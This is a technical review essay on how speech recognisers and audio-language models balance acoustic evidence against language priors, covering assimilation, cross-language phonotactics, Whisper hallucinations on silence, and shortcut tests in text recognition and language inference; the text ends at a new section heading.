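A recogniser can be right to depart from the sound, and it does not always need a language prior to do so. English speakers often say "clean pan" as "cleam pan" because they close their lips early for the *p*, a change called assimilation. In *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024) tested whether Wav2Vec2 recovers the intended word. They compared "cleam pan" with "cleam spoon", where the *s* gives a speaker no reason to turn *n* into *m*.

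A Wav2Vec2 model fine-tuned with CTC transcribed 48 recordings where assimilation was natural and 48 where it was not. The consonant had changed completely in all of them. The model wrote the original consonant in about three quarters of the natural cases and 40% of the others.

Bayes' rule separates two reasons a recogniser might write "clean" for the sound "cleam". First, people who mean "clean pan" often say "cleam pan". This belongs to the acoustic term, p(x|y), and a recogniser can use it without any preference for common words. Second, "clean" is a word and "cleam" isn't, which belongs to the language prior. The difference between "pan" and "spoon" points to the first reason, and the 40% in unnatural contexts suggests that the second also matters.

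A further experiment supports this reading. In "a quick rum picks you up", the changed form of "run" is also a word. Pouw and colleagues found that the model restored the *n* much less often than in the earlier experiment, though still more often before "picks" than in "a quick rum does you good". When both forms are words, the prior is less likely to override the sound. The two experiments used different sentences and speakers, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but repeating the experiment with another speaker gave similar results.

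The prior also seems to be local. Putting "It's best to start the day with a burst of activity" before the sentence about the quick rum makes "run" more likely. People take this into account, but Wav2Vec2 restored the original consonant at the same rate with or without the added sentence. In a brief check, Whisper, which has an autoregressive decoder, restored the original consonant more often than Wav2Vec2, but the added sentence did not change its rate either.

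Pouw and colleagues also traced how the next word affects the consonant. The model transcribed one recording as "thin packet" and another as "thim leaflet", although the speaker said "thim" in both. The researchers then reran the second recording while replacing parts of the network's activity with activity from the first. Replacing the output of a single component in one of the first five layers, only during the *l* of "leaflet", with its output during the *p* of "packet" could change "thim" to "thin". Replacing it for the whole word had no greater effect, so the *p* was enough to change the transcription in this example. Several other examples gave a similar result for these components.

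### A change of language

Using an English recogniser on another language creates many conflicts, because the other language allows sequences that English does not. Other things also change, however. The language may have phones that the recogniser has no output symbols for, the phones it shares with English may sound different, and the recordings usually come from different speakers and microphones.

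Feng, Żelasko and colleagues (2020), in *How Phonotactics Affect Multilingual and Zero-shot ASR Performance*, separated some of these effects using a hybrid recogniser, whose sound model and phone-sequence model can be swapped independently. For each of 13 languages, they trained both models on the other 12 and tested them on the language left out. Then they replaced only the phone-sequence model with one for the language being tested.

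| Sound model trained on | Sequence model trained on | Phone error rate, average of 13 languages |
|---|---|---|
| The other 12 languages | The other 12 languages | 81.2% |
| The other 12 languages | The test language | 69.8% |
| The test language | The test language | 31.8% |

Correct phonotactics lowered the error rate by 11 percentage points, and training on the sounds of the language lowered it by another 38. The wrong phonotactics therefore added a substantial number of errors, but most of the added errors came from unfamiliar sounds. The effect of phonotactics varied by language. Using the correct phonotactics reduced the error rate from 64.6% to 33.9% for Spanish but did not improve it for Lao.

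A three-phone sequence model from the other languages increased errors in five languages and reduced them in eight, compared with a model that counted only how common each phone was. The five languages with more errors all came from a collection with little noise, and the eight with fewer all came from one with more difficult recordings. This fits the idea that even a poor prior can help when the sound is unclear, although the languages in the two collections also differ.

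The recogniser had no symbol for phones that occurred only in the test language, so these always counted as errors. Most phones found in four or fewer of the languages had error rates close to 100%, while most found in at least 11 had far lower rates. Ignoring errors that involved only tones or other details reduced the error rate over all the languages from 82.6% to 75.2%.

The same question arises for recent networks, where the phonotactics can't be replaced separately. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* compares three ways of building a phone recogniser from WavLM and the English recordings of TIMIT. Two retrain the whole network, one with CTC and the other with a frame-level method that assigns a phone to every time step. The third, the paper's own method SPAM, leaves the network unchanged. It measures how strongly each time step expresses features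 such as voicing, divides the recording into segments, and labels each segment with the phone whose features match best.

| Method | PFER, TIMIT | PFER, accented English | PFER, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 7.2% | 13.6% | 22.0% |
| Frame-level | 8.7% | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| SPAM | 22.9% | 23.0% | 28.9% |

The paper reports that error rates rise by 180% to 360% on the multilingual test sets for the two retrained networks, but by only 10% to 50% for SPAM. It claims on this basis that the retrained networks overfit to English phonotactics. These relative increases exaggerate the contrast, because SPAM starts with three times as many errors as CTC. CTC's error rate rises by 14.8 percentage points and SPAM's by 6.0, and CTC still makes fewer errors than SPAM on every multilingual test set.

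SPAM's high starting PFER comes largely from errors in finding the boundaries between phones. When SPAM is given the true boundaries, its PFER falls to 11.1% on TIMIT and 8.4% on the 95 languages of VoxAngeles. This supports the claim that its way of identifying phones works across languages. But SPAM differs from the other methods in more than how it treats sequences. It can write any phone in PanPhon's catalogue, including those absent from English, and because it doesn't retrain WavLM, it can't overfit the network to TIMIT's speakers or recording conditions.

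Missing phones can explain some of the rise in CTC's errors, though perhaps not much of it, because PFER rises only slightly when a recogniser chooses a similar phone. If a third of the phones in a test had no English symbol, and the closest English phone always differed in 3 of the 24 features, choosing that phone would add only about 4 percentage points. Leaving the phone out or choosing a distant substitute would add more. Unfamiliar sounds are also harder to recognise even when no symbol is missing. SPAM has a symbol for every phone, but its PFER with true boundaries was still 9.4% on phones absent from TIMIT, compared with 6.4% on the rest.

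The results on accented English suggest another cause. CTC's error rate nearly doubles on this speech, although the speakers are reading English sentences. Accents can introduce foreign sound patterns, but new speakers and recording conditions probably account for part of the rise, and they would also affect the multilingual tests.

It's also unclear why English phonotactics would hurt the frame-level network so much more than the CTC one, since both can use the whole recording. A simpler possibility is that the frame-level network's prediction changes during an unfamiliar sound, so it outputs several phones instead of one, and each extra phone counts as an error. Separate insertion counts would help to check this, but the paper doesn't report them.

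Models trained only on English can perform very differently depending on their training labels and recordings. On VoxAngeles, *HuPER* reports a PFER of 19% for its own recogniser and 35% for a Wav2Vec2 model trained on dictionary pronunciations of LJSpeech, a single-speaker collection. The transcribed speech used to train both models contained only English phone sequences, so exposure to English phonotactics can't by itself explain the gap. HuPER has just 42 output symbols, yet it did slightly better than the multilingual ZIPA model, which scored 21% in the same comparison.

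Overfitting to English phonotactics remains a reasonable explanation for part of the loss, but transfer between languages is a weak test of it. A better test would use foreign words whose phones all occur in English, but in an order English doesn't allow. For example, German "Knie" (knee) begins with *kn*, while "Kino" (cinema) begins with *k* and "nie" (never) with *n*. The same speakers would record all three words, with similarly clear consonants. If an English-trained recogniser then made more errors on the *k* and *n* in "Knie" than at the start of the other two words, missing phones and unfamiliar voices could not explain the difference.

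## When does relying on language patterns help, and when does it harm?

People also rely on language patterns when they listen, and it usually helps them. In Richard Warren's 1970 experiment, a cough replaced the first *s* in "legislatures", and listeners still heard the whole word. William Ganong showed in 1980 that word knowledge also affects sounds that are present but unclear. He varied a consonant in steps from *d* to *t*, and listeners tended to hear the ambiguous versions as whichever consonant made a real word, such as "dash" rather than "tash", or "task" rather than "dask". Massaro and Cohen's listeners used phonotactics in much the same way.

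People can set such expectations aside, however. *HuPER* cites research showing that listeners can concentrate on the sounds themselves when a task requires it.

### Why a weak signal calls for the prior

Bayes' rule produces this behaviour without any special mechanism. As a recording gets noisier, the acoustic term shrinks and the prior stays the same, so the prior has more influence on the outcome. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which speakers say *r* 50 times as often as *n* after an initial *b*.

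| Sound favours the correct phone by | Errors, sound alone | Errors, sound and prior | Share of *n*'s written as *r*, sound and prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 2% | 100% |
| 20 to 1 | 4.8% | 2% | 100% |
| 200 to 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The prior removes most errors when the sound is weak and makes no difference when the sound is strong. In the first two rows, the recogniser misses every *n*, but the average still improves because so few speakers say *n*.

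Suppose a child says *n* for *r* half the time, so the correct prior for this child is even. When the sound favours one phone by 20 to 1, a recogniser that used only the sound would get 4.8% of these phones wrong. A recogniser that keeps the usual prior of 50 to 1 for *r* gets half of them wrong, because the prior outweighs the sound. This prior helps with most speakers in a noisy room, but it multiplies this child's errors by about ten, even in a fairly clear recording.

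### Using word knowledge only when the recogniser is unsure

*HuPER* includes a system that tries to get the benefit without the harm, by using word knowledge only when its phone recogniser is uncertain. At each time step it computes an uncertainty score:

d = ½(1 − m) + ½h

Here m is the gap between the two highest phone probabilities. The entropy term h measures how widely the probabilities are spread, from 0 when one phone has all of the probability to 1 when all phones are equally likely. With 42 phones, probabilities of 90% and 10% for the top two give a score of 0.14, and probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% for the top three give 0.58. The average over all time steps is the score for the recording, and the system then proceeds as follows:

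1. If the score is at or below a threshold, it outputs the recogniser's phones unchanged.
2. If the score is higher, it combines the phone probabilities with a pronunciation dictionary and a language model to find the likeliest words.
3. It converts those words back into phones, allowing for pronunciation variants and for extra, missing or wrong phones, and picks the sequence that best fits the recording.

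The researchers tested this on about an hour of reading aloud by 35 people with primary progressive aphasia, a disease that gradually destroys language abilities. Human annotators had transcribed the phones these speakers actually produced.

| Method | PFER | Recordings refined with word knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Phone recogniser alone | 0.44 | None |
| Switching by uncertainty | 0.38 | 31% |
| Passage text supplied | 0.32 | All |

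The improvement from 0.44 to 0.38 would probably be smaller on new recordings, because the researchers chose the threshold of 0.573 for giving the lowest average error on the same recordings used to measure the improvement.

The gain also comes from very few recordings. *HuPER*'s failure analysis sorts 74 recordings into categories and gives the average error for each. In five recordings, the recogniser had mostly produced long bursts of invented phones, and refinement cut the average PFER from 2.21 to 1.02. The published averages imply that switching raised the PFER slightly on the other 69, from about 0.31 to about 0.33. Refining every recording would have left the overall average almost unchanged.

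Refinement increased the error on at least 27 of the 74 recordings. In 11 of these, the system had guessed the wrong words. When one speaker read "Well he is nearly ninety three years old", the system guessed "well nigh thistle", and the PFER rose from 0.36 to 0.66. Supplying the correct sentence instead lowered it to 0.31. In the other 16, even the correct sentence increased the error, which *HuPER* attributes to constraints that were too rigid for the speaker's pronunciation.

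The uncertainty score also can't show whether the recogniser's confidence comes from clear sound or a language prior. If a recogniser had learned to write "brick" for "bnick" with 94% confidence, its uncertainty score would be low, and the system would pass the error through unchanged.

When someone reads aloud, the text they are reading is a much better prior than a guess. *Prompting Whisper for Improved Verbatim Transcription and End-to-end Miscue Detection* (2025) gave Whisper the intended text as a prompt and asked it to transcribe what the reader actually said. This improved transcripts of children's and atypical speech more than fine-tuning without the text did. But on the atypical speech, a baseline that assumed the reader had made no mistakes also scored well, because the readers rarely departed from the text. That baseline cannot detect any of the reading errors a teacher would want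 to find.

### Speakers whom the prior does not fit

Language learners depart from the usual patterns in grammar as well as pronunciation. *When Speech Recognition Gets Too Helpful for Language Learning*, by Speak, which makes a language-learning app, argues that a recogniser that corrects a learner's grammar "deletes the evidence the learner needed". It recommends basing feedback on a faithful transcript, even if the learner sees a tidier one.

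*LLMersion* (2026) describes a home language tutor whose grammar coach reads a transcript from a Whisper-type recogniser, so the coach "corrects what was recognized, not what was said". If a learner says "he go" and the recogniser writes "he goes", the coach misses the mistake.

Word error rate does not show how often a recogniser corrects a speaker's grammar, because it counts a corrected verb ending the same way as a misheard word. To measure this directly, researchers would mark every grammatical error in a verbatim transcript and calculate the share that the recogniser corrected. Such counts exist for pronunciation, as in the L2-ARCTIC results for ZIPA and Wav2Vec2Phoneme, but they do not cover grammar. Both systems output phones, so only the sound patterns they have learned could lead them to favour "he goes" over "he go".

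The human reference transcript has to be free of repairs too. For *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), a study of online Spanish classes, transcribers corrected Zoom's automatic transcripts but deliberately kept the learners' non-standard forms. Starting from an automatic transcript could have led them to accept its repairs, so other annotators transcribed a small subset from the audio alone, and their transcripts agreed closely with the corrected ones.

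Repairs could also distort research on how people learn languages. *Beyond ASR Transcription Accuracy* (Koizumi, 2026) examined whether Whisper transcripts of 107 Japanese learners of English can be used to measure proficiency by the variety of grammatical constructions each learner uses. If a recogniser completes a half-formed construction, the measure counts the recogniser's grammar as the learner's.

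Recognisers leave some things out of learner transcripts for reasons that have little to do with unclear sound. *Acoustically Precise Hesitation Tagging Is Essential for End-to-End Verbatim Transcription Systems* (2025) points out that most large collections of training speech come with edited transcripts, which leave out "um" and "uh". A recogniser trained on them learns to omit hesitations, however clearly the speaker produces them. Masking the neighbouring words would not reveal this, just as it would not reveal that a recogniser writes *t* for every tap.

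With disordered speech, adding a second language model does not reliably help. In *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), GPT-4 corrected recognisers' transcripts, with instructions to change as little as possible. On average, this did not improve Whisper's transcripts on most measures. Results improved when the researchers discarded the failed corrections, so GPT-4 repaired some transcripts and damaged others. As with *HuPER*'s refinement, it is hard to know in advance which transcripts will improve.

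### Accents and dialects

Large language models learn mostly from standard written English, so a recogniser with a stronger language model might be expected to do more harm. Ginjala and colleagues tested this on recordings of American speakers from seven ethnic groups. The speakers read from the same set of prompts, so differences in vocabulary could not explain differences in error rates. All nine recognisers made the most errors on Black speakers. The table compares three of the recognisers.

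| Recogniser | WER, Black speakers | Highest group WER divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2, CTC without a language model | 41.6% | 1.58 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 3.13 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, large language model as decoder | 8.5% | 3.03 |

The recogniser without a language model has the fairest ratio, but it is by far the worst for Black speakers because it performs badly for everybody. It was trained on only 960 hours of audiobooks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the language model. It does show that removing the language model does not guarantee better results for speakers of a non-standard dialect. As a group, the systems that use large language models as decoders were no less fair than Whisper, and one of them, Granite 8B, had a ratio of 2.28.

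On Indian-accented English, Whisper's inserted words amounted to 3.2% of the words spoken for the small version, 1.5% for medium and 9.6% for large-v3. On American accents, large-v3's rate was only 1.0%. Of its 495 insertions on the Indian-accented recordings, 43% belonged to repetition loops, 48% were function words and similar filler, and 9% changed the meaning. When one speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", Whisper wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". All five recognisers with large language models stayed below 3.1% on the same recordings, so a more powerful source of language patterns doesn't necessarily lead to more invented text.

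A setting chosen by the user can affect a recogniser's output more than anything the recogniser has learned. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor and Bhatti (2026) played recordings that joined clips in two languages to current dictation systems. With only English selected, systems from Google and Deepgram and a copy of Whisper lost the non-English part in 86% to 99% of recordings. With both languages selected, they lost it in 33% to 46%. Selecting English sets the recogniser to handle English alone, and in these systems that setting usually outweighed clear speech in another language. Three other systems, including OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe, lost the non-English part in at most 20% of recordings.

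### When nobody is speaking

A recording without speech is in effect one with 100% of its speech masked. The correct transcript is empty, so any text a recogniser produces is invented, which researchers call a hallucination.

The problem matters for ordinary recordings because speech contains pauses. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips of people with and without aphasia through Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these fabrications were harmful, for example by adding violence. Fabrications were more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

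Hallucination rates are far higher for recordings with no speech. The largest test, by Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, used 301,317 files of everyday sounds, artificial noise and silence.

| Test of Whisper large-v3 | Audio | Files with invented words | Files with any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | Sounds, noise and silence | 40.3% | Not given |
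| Zolkepli | Quiet room tone, 42 clips | 61.9% | 100% |
| Zolkepli | Music, 600 clips | 97.0% | 100% |
| Zolkepli | Other sounds, 1,168 clips | 89.9% | 100% |

Hallucination rates depend heavily on how hallucination is defined. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) counts any output as a hallucination, so a lone full stop counts as much as an invented sentence. The rates also depend on the type of audio. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports rates of 95% for large-v3 and 67% for the small version on one collection of city noises, but 75% and 82% on another collection of sounds.

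The length of a sound by itself affects how often Whisper invents text. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds to fixed lengths, Whisper invented text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty seconds. The same sound usually produced different text at different lengths, so the character of the sound does not determine the text.

### Where the invented text comes from

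Zolkepli attributes the invented text to Whisper's language prior. When the audio contains no evidence of words, the decoder continues to write fluent text. It has no symbol for silence, so its only alternative is to stop, whereas a CTC model can output blanks.

A general prior over English is only part of the explanation, because it does not account for which phrases appear. Barański and colleagues found that "thank you" made up 25% of the invented outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10%. Whisper also wrote "subtitles by the amara org community" (0.46% of outputs) almost as often as "bye" (0.56%). A language model built from Wikipedia text gives the subtitle credit a probability at least ten billion times lower than "bye", so the credit would almost certainly not have appeared if Whisper were sampling from ordinary English.

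The more likely source is online video. Whisper learned from videos whose subtitles often include a credit or a farewell over closing music or silence, so it learned to associate such text with the absence of speech. In terms of Bayes' rule, silence acts as evidence for those phrases. Silence is therefore a poor stand-in for "no evidence" when testing Whisper, since what it writes in a silent gap may reflect subtitling habits more than expectations about English.

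Ginjala and colleagues also inserted silence into recordings without removing any speech, which provides a useful control for masking tests. The error rate rose almost in proportion to the length of the silence for Whisper and Granite, but barely changed for Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen. Lost acoustic evidence cannot explain the rise, because the recognisers still had all of the original speech. When the added silence equalled a quarter of the recording's length, Whisper's small version made 4.2 times as many errors on African accents as before, while its errors on Canadian accents hardly changed. Text that a recogniser invents during pauses can therefore look like a failure to recognise an accent.

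The behaviour may spread to other systems, because developers often train new recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out the ones that look invented. Zolkepli argues that filtering hides the problem without fixing it, because the new model never sees a silent recording paired with an empty transcript. Ordinary speech collections also hide it, since their recordings are cut to contain speech. A search for invented text and loops found them in 0.4% of clips from GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and videos cut this way, and in 55% of clips from AudioSet, whose clips come from similar sources but are not cut this way.

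### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a detector that removes non-speech audio before the recogniser runs. Barański and colleagues added sounds before and after correctly transcribed sentences, which raised Whisper's WER to 104.8%. The Silero detector reduced it to 8.0%. Without a detector, deleting repeated text and a list of known phrases from the transcript reduced it to 17.1%. Combining the two methods reduced it to 6.5%.

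A detector can also delete real speech. In Mansoor and Bhatti's tests, where one speaker whispered scripted English dictations, Qwen3-ASR's 32% error came from the detector in front of it. Making the detector less strict reduced the error to 6%. A list of phrases has a similar weakness, because people do say "thanks for watching". Barański and colleagues therefore left common expressions such as "thank you" off their list, although it was the most frequent invention.

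Other remedies change the recogniser. *Calm-Whisper* switched off attention components in the decoder one at a time to find those that cause the problem. Developers can also train on non-speech recordings with empty transcripts. A Malay version of Whisper trained partly in this way wrote words for 16.7% of the room-tone clips, compared with 59.5% for the version it was built from. But when Zolkepli tested both on recordings of a synthetic voice actually saying commonly invented phrases, the new version recovered 41% of the phrases and the earlier version recovered 68%.

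Zolkepli concludes that the Malay model had learned to write less in general. That is probably part of the explanation, but the model had also lost most of its ability in languages other than Malay and English, which may have affected the results because the test phrases come from 83 languages. A better-controlled experiment compares 33 pairs of models trained from Whisper large-v3. Both models in each pair were trained on non-speech recordings, and one was also trained on recordings of the commonly invented phrases. The model with the additional training recovered more spoken phrases in 32 pairs and, more surprisingly, wrote fewer words on real recordings without speech in 31.

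The model that Zolkepli judges best shows that the conflict has not gone away.

| Model | Words written on real audio without speech | Spoken phrases recovered | WER, LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Trained on non-speech only | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% |
| Trained on non-speech and spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |

The last two rows show one of the two pairs in which adding spoken phrases increased the amount of invented text. The figures for recovered phrases may be somewhat inflated, because the same speech synthesisers produced both the training and test recordings.

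### Audio-language models

Audio-language models are large language models that accept sound as well as text and can follow instructions about the sound. They have the richest language priors of any system discussed here. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked two of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, to write phonetic transcriptions for the PRiSM benchmark.

On the Speech Accent Archive, Gemini had a PFER of 13.2%, compared with 10.2% for the text-only pronunciation model. The text-only model was given the correct words, but every speaker reads the same well-known passage, so Gemini could have matched it by recognising the passage and writing dictionary pronunciations. Gemini's attempts to transcribe the accents made its transcriptions less accurate than if it had ignored them.

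Qwen3-Omni scored 9.1%, close to the best specialised recognisers, but this does not show that it tracked the accents well. In the test that identifies speakers' first languages from transcripts, Qwen3-Omni scored 30.5 and Gemini 22.3, both below all the wav2vec 2.0 phone recognisers.

The instructions may have led both models to rely on their priors. Their task was to work out the speaker's accent, but for unclear sounds the instructions were to give the "single most probable phoneme". A model that follows this literally will replace unusual sounds with common ones. Repeating the test with instructions to transcribe only what is audible would show how much the wording matters.

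Runaway outputs inflated Gemini's average PFER on the DoReCo languages to 105.3%. Only 1% of its transcripts had a PFER above 100%, so if all recordings were equally long, those transcripts would have to contain at least 49 wrong phones for every phone spoken to produce that average. Qwen3-Omni's average was higher, at 150.2%, although 91% of its transcripts were below 50% and only 6% were above 100%. The typical transcript therefore had a much lower error rate than the average, but someone documenting a language would still have to find and remove the runaway ones.

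Both models also favoured particular answers when identifying an accent or a place. Qwen3-Omni answered New Delhi almost every time it was asked where in northern India a Hindi speaker came from. Gemini labelled more than a quarter of the Slavic and South Asian accents in English as Romance, the group that includes Spanish and Italian. Its score fell from 32.7 to 24.9 when it was allowed to reason at length before answering. Still, 32.7 was the best score of any system on that test, so Gemini was clearly using some information from the voices.

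### When a written text contradicts the recording

Audio-language models often receive text along with the sound, such as an earlier conversation or a draft transcript. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) tests whether they follow the audio or the text when the two disagree. Each of its 57,602 test items, which cover eight languages, pairs a recording with a transcript containing one wrong detail, such as "five cats" for "three cats". The model then answers a question by choosing between the two versions. Its instructions warn that the transcript may contain errors and tell it to answer from what it hears.

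| Model | Correct with audio only | Followed the false transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% |
| Ultravox | 82.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% |

Poor recognition partly explains the result for the last two models, but it explains very little of it for Gemini, which answers nearly every question correctly from the recording alone. Billa also replaced the recording with an accurate transcript, so that the models had to choose between two texts. Gemini then followed the false text 1.6% of the time and GPT-4o 0.9%, so they could follow the instruction well enough when both sources were written.

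A false transcript influences a model differently from a language prior. "Five cats" is no more likely than "three cats" in English, so these models are giving weight to the transcript, much as *HuPER* does when it receives the passage text. How much weight they give it depends on how the prompt describes it. In English and Japanese, telling Gemini that the transcript was deliberately corrupted reduced the rate at which it followed the false text from 19.0% to 3.8%, as one would expect of a system that weighs sources by their reliability. Asking it to transcribe the recording before answering raised the rate to 33%. Gemini also followed the false text more often in Chinese (32% of items) than in English (8%).

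Text has even more influence when it conflicts with the speaker's voice rather than the spoken words. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tested six models on written text that conflicted with a speaker's emotion, identity or sarcasm. On average, the models' answers followed the text in 78% of cases, or 86% excluding the sarcasm items.

The acoustic information does seem to reach the models. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, examined the internal activity of audio-language models and found that conflicting text suppresses the audio information without erasing it. When they strengthened the audio's activity by copying it from late layers of the network back into earlier ones, the models followed the text less often, without any retraining. Billa's training experiments with Ultravox are consistent with this. Retraining only the part that converts sound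 into input for the language model made Ultravox follow false text more often, while retraining the language model itself made it do so less.

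## What can these tests show about shortcut learning in other systems?

Software that reads text in photographs, such as shop signs, can get a letter right from its shape or because that letter usually comes next, much as a speech recogniser can rely on acoustic evidence or language priors. Some of these systems use CTC and others write one letter at a time, so the comparison between architectures applies to them too.

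### Unusual words on signs

In *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?*, Zhang (2026) ranked the images in six standard English test sets by how rare the word in each image was in a reference vocabulary, and again by how rare the word's least common three-letter sequence was. Dividing each ranking into fifths gives a grid of 25 cells. The cell with the rarest words and rarest sequences holds 474 images.

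Nine specialised readers got 89% to 97% of all words right, but their accuracy was 10 to 18 percentage points lower in the rarest corner than in the middle cell.

| Reader | Decoding | Middle cell | Rarest corner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARSeq | Autoregressive | 99.1% | 85.2% | 13.9 points |
| SVTRv2 | CTC | 98.2% | 87.8% | 10.5 points |
| CRNN | CTC | 92.6% | 74.7% | 17.9 points |

Rare letter sequences lowered PARSeq's score by only 0.1 points when the word was common, but by 7.6 points when the word was rare. Many of its errors turned something unfamiliar into an English word. For example, it read the misspelling "VEICHLES" as "VEHICLES" and "Reking" as "Relishing". But it also read "GASTRONOMY" as "INKHEN", which doesn't fit this pattern.

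Zhang blames the autoregressive decoder, partly because of these errors and partly because of three measurements inside PARSeq. The measurements are weak evidence:

- PARSeq's average confidence in its wrong answers was 93% in the rarest corner and 89% in the middle. But it got under 1% of the middle images wrong, so the 89% probably comes from a handful of errors.
- A simple classifier could tell whether an image belonged to the rarest corner more easily from the decoder's activity than from the encoder's. A decoder has to represent the letters it is about to write, so their rarity would show up there whether or not it caused any errors.
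- With rare sequences, the decoder spread its attention more widely over its own earlier output, relative to its attention over the image. This measures how widely attention is spread, and not how much influence the earlier output had.

In a more direct comparison between readers, SVTRv2 beat PARSeq by 2.5 points in the rarest corner (p = 0.02), a net gain of 12 images. None of 16 other remedies, such as retraining on scrambled words, had a clear effect. But if none of the 17 remedies worked and the tests were independent, there would still be a 29% chance of at least one result this strong by luck.

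Zhang estimates that the switch to CTC closes about a quarter of the gap, which shrinks from 13.9 to 10.5 points. However, 0.9 points of this reduction come from SVTRv2 doing worse than PARSeq in the middle cell. The gain in the corner is 18% of PARSeq's gap.

The two readers also differ in more than decoding. They are separately published models with 23.8 million and 19.8 million parameters, and Zhang did not train one encoder with both kinds of decoder. CRNN also uses CTC, yet it has the widest gap of the nine. The Chinese version of SVTRv2 has a gap of 18.1 points on a similar test with Chinese characters.

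SVTRv2 also reads "VEICHLES" as "VEHICLES". Zhang shows six images that both readers got wrong, and the readers gave the same wrong answer for five of them. CTC text readers therefore seem to have a prior over words, as CTC speech recognisers do. Zhang suggests that the prior comes from training both kinds of reader on whole English words. The experiment is fair evidence that readers do worse on unfamiliar spellings, but weak evidence that autoregressive decoding is the main reason.

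### Answers that need no evidence

Researchers who work on written language have a simpler test, in which they withhold part of the input. In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It has to determine whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open, which should be impossible without seeing the premise.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, trained a model on only the hypotheses from SNLI, a widely used collection of premise-hypothesis pairs. It got 70.1% right, compared with 88.3% for a model that had both sentences. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues in their choice of words. In such collections, for instance, "sleeping" often appears in hypotheses that contradict their premises.

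It is tempting to conclude that models trained on SNLI ignore the premise. That runs together three different claims:

1. A model could guess the answer without the evidence.
2. A particular model does guess it, even when it has the evidence.
3. That model would fail if the pattern behind its guesses no longer held.

The hypothesis-only result shows only that guessing is possible, because the model that guessed is different from the one that normally receives both sentences. A model that relies on a pattern may still succeed when the pattern doesn't hold. In the "bnick" example, a prior of 50 to 1 influences every transcription, but a clear *n* overrides it. A model can also fail on new data for reasons unrelated to guessing.

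A low score without the premise does not prove that a dataset has no shortcuts. Feng and colleagues showed this by planting a code word in both the premise and the hypothesis. Together, the two code words revealed the answer, but neither was any use alone. A model given both sentences could get everything right without understanding either, and a test that withheld one sentence would miss the shortcut.

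A milder version appeared in the real data. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised the hypothesis-only model's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples it had got wrong. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and only the word "camera" from the premise, the model correctly answered that the two sentences contradict each other, probably because children in the training data smile at cameras.

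Masking could miss the same kind of pattern in speech. A recogniser might predict the rest of a word only after detecting its first consonant. If a test silences the whole word, the recogniser may leave a gap in the transcript, and the test would not reveal this prediction.

### Changing the evidence instead of removing it

Researchers can test whether a model does guess by keeping the hypothesis and changing the premise so that the guess becomes wrong. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this by hand in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose examples that simple models could get right from superficial clues, usually in the hypothesis alone. In one example, the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", and the premise put the girl in a lush green field. They edited the premise to put her in the Sahara, which changed the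 correct answer from contradiction to implication.

The model tested in the paper got 91% of ordinary SNLI examples right and, on average, 73% of the 300 edited ones. It had clearly learned to use the premise as well as the hypothesis, consistent with the paper's title. But when the edit changed the answer from "left open" to "implied", accuracy was only 42%, compared with 76% to 90% for the other five kinds of edit. Clues in the hypothesis may still have had some influence, although people also disagreed about some of the edited examples.

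Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the idea in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* by replacing one part of the input with the corresponding part of a randomly chosen example, which almost always makes the two parts unrelated. A model that uses both parts should then change its answer to "left open", or to "no answer" if it is answering questions about a passage. Swapping also avoids some of the problems caused by unfamiliar blanks.

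| Dataset | Best score from part of the input | Answers that changed after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, language inference | 61.7% | 47% to 82%, depending on the model |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension | 98.5% | 98% to 99.5% |

The answers in SQuAD 2.0 appear to be far easier to guess than those in MNLI. Yet models trained on SQuAD 2.0 almost always changed their answer after the swap, while models trained on MNLI often kept theirs. How easily a dataset's answers can be guessed is therefore a poor guide to whether a model trained on it guesses.

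A model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would pass the swap test, because randomly paired sentences rarely do. A high score is also easy to train for. Adding swapped pairs to the training data raised one model's rate of changed answers on MNLI from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model may have learned to use the premise better, or only to spot unrelated sentences.

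In speech, the equivalent is to replace a sound with another sound instead of silence. Conflict tests such as "bnick" do this, so they are worth running alongside masking.

### Questions about pictures

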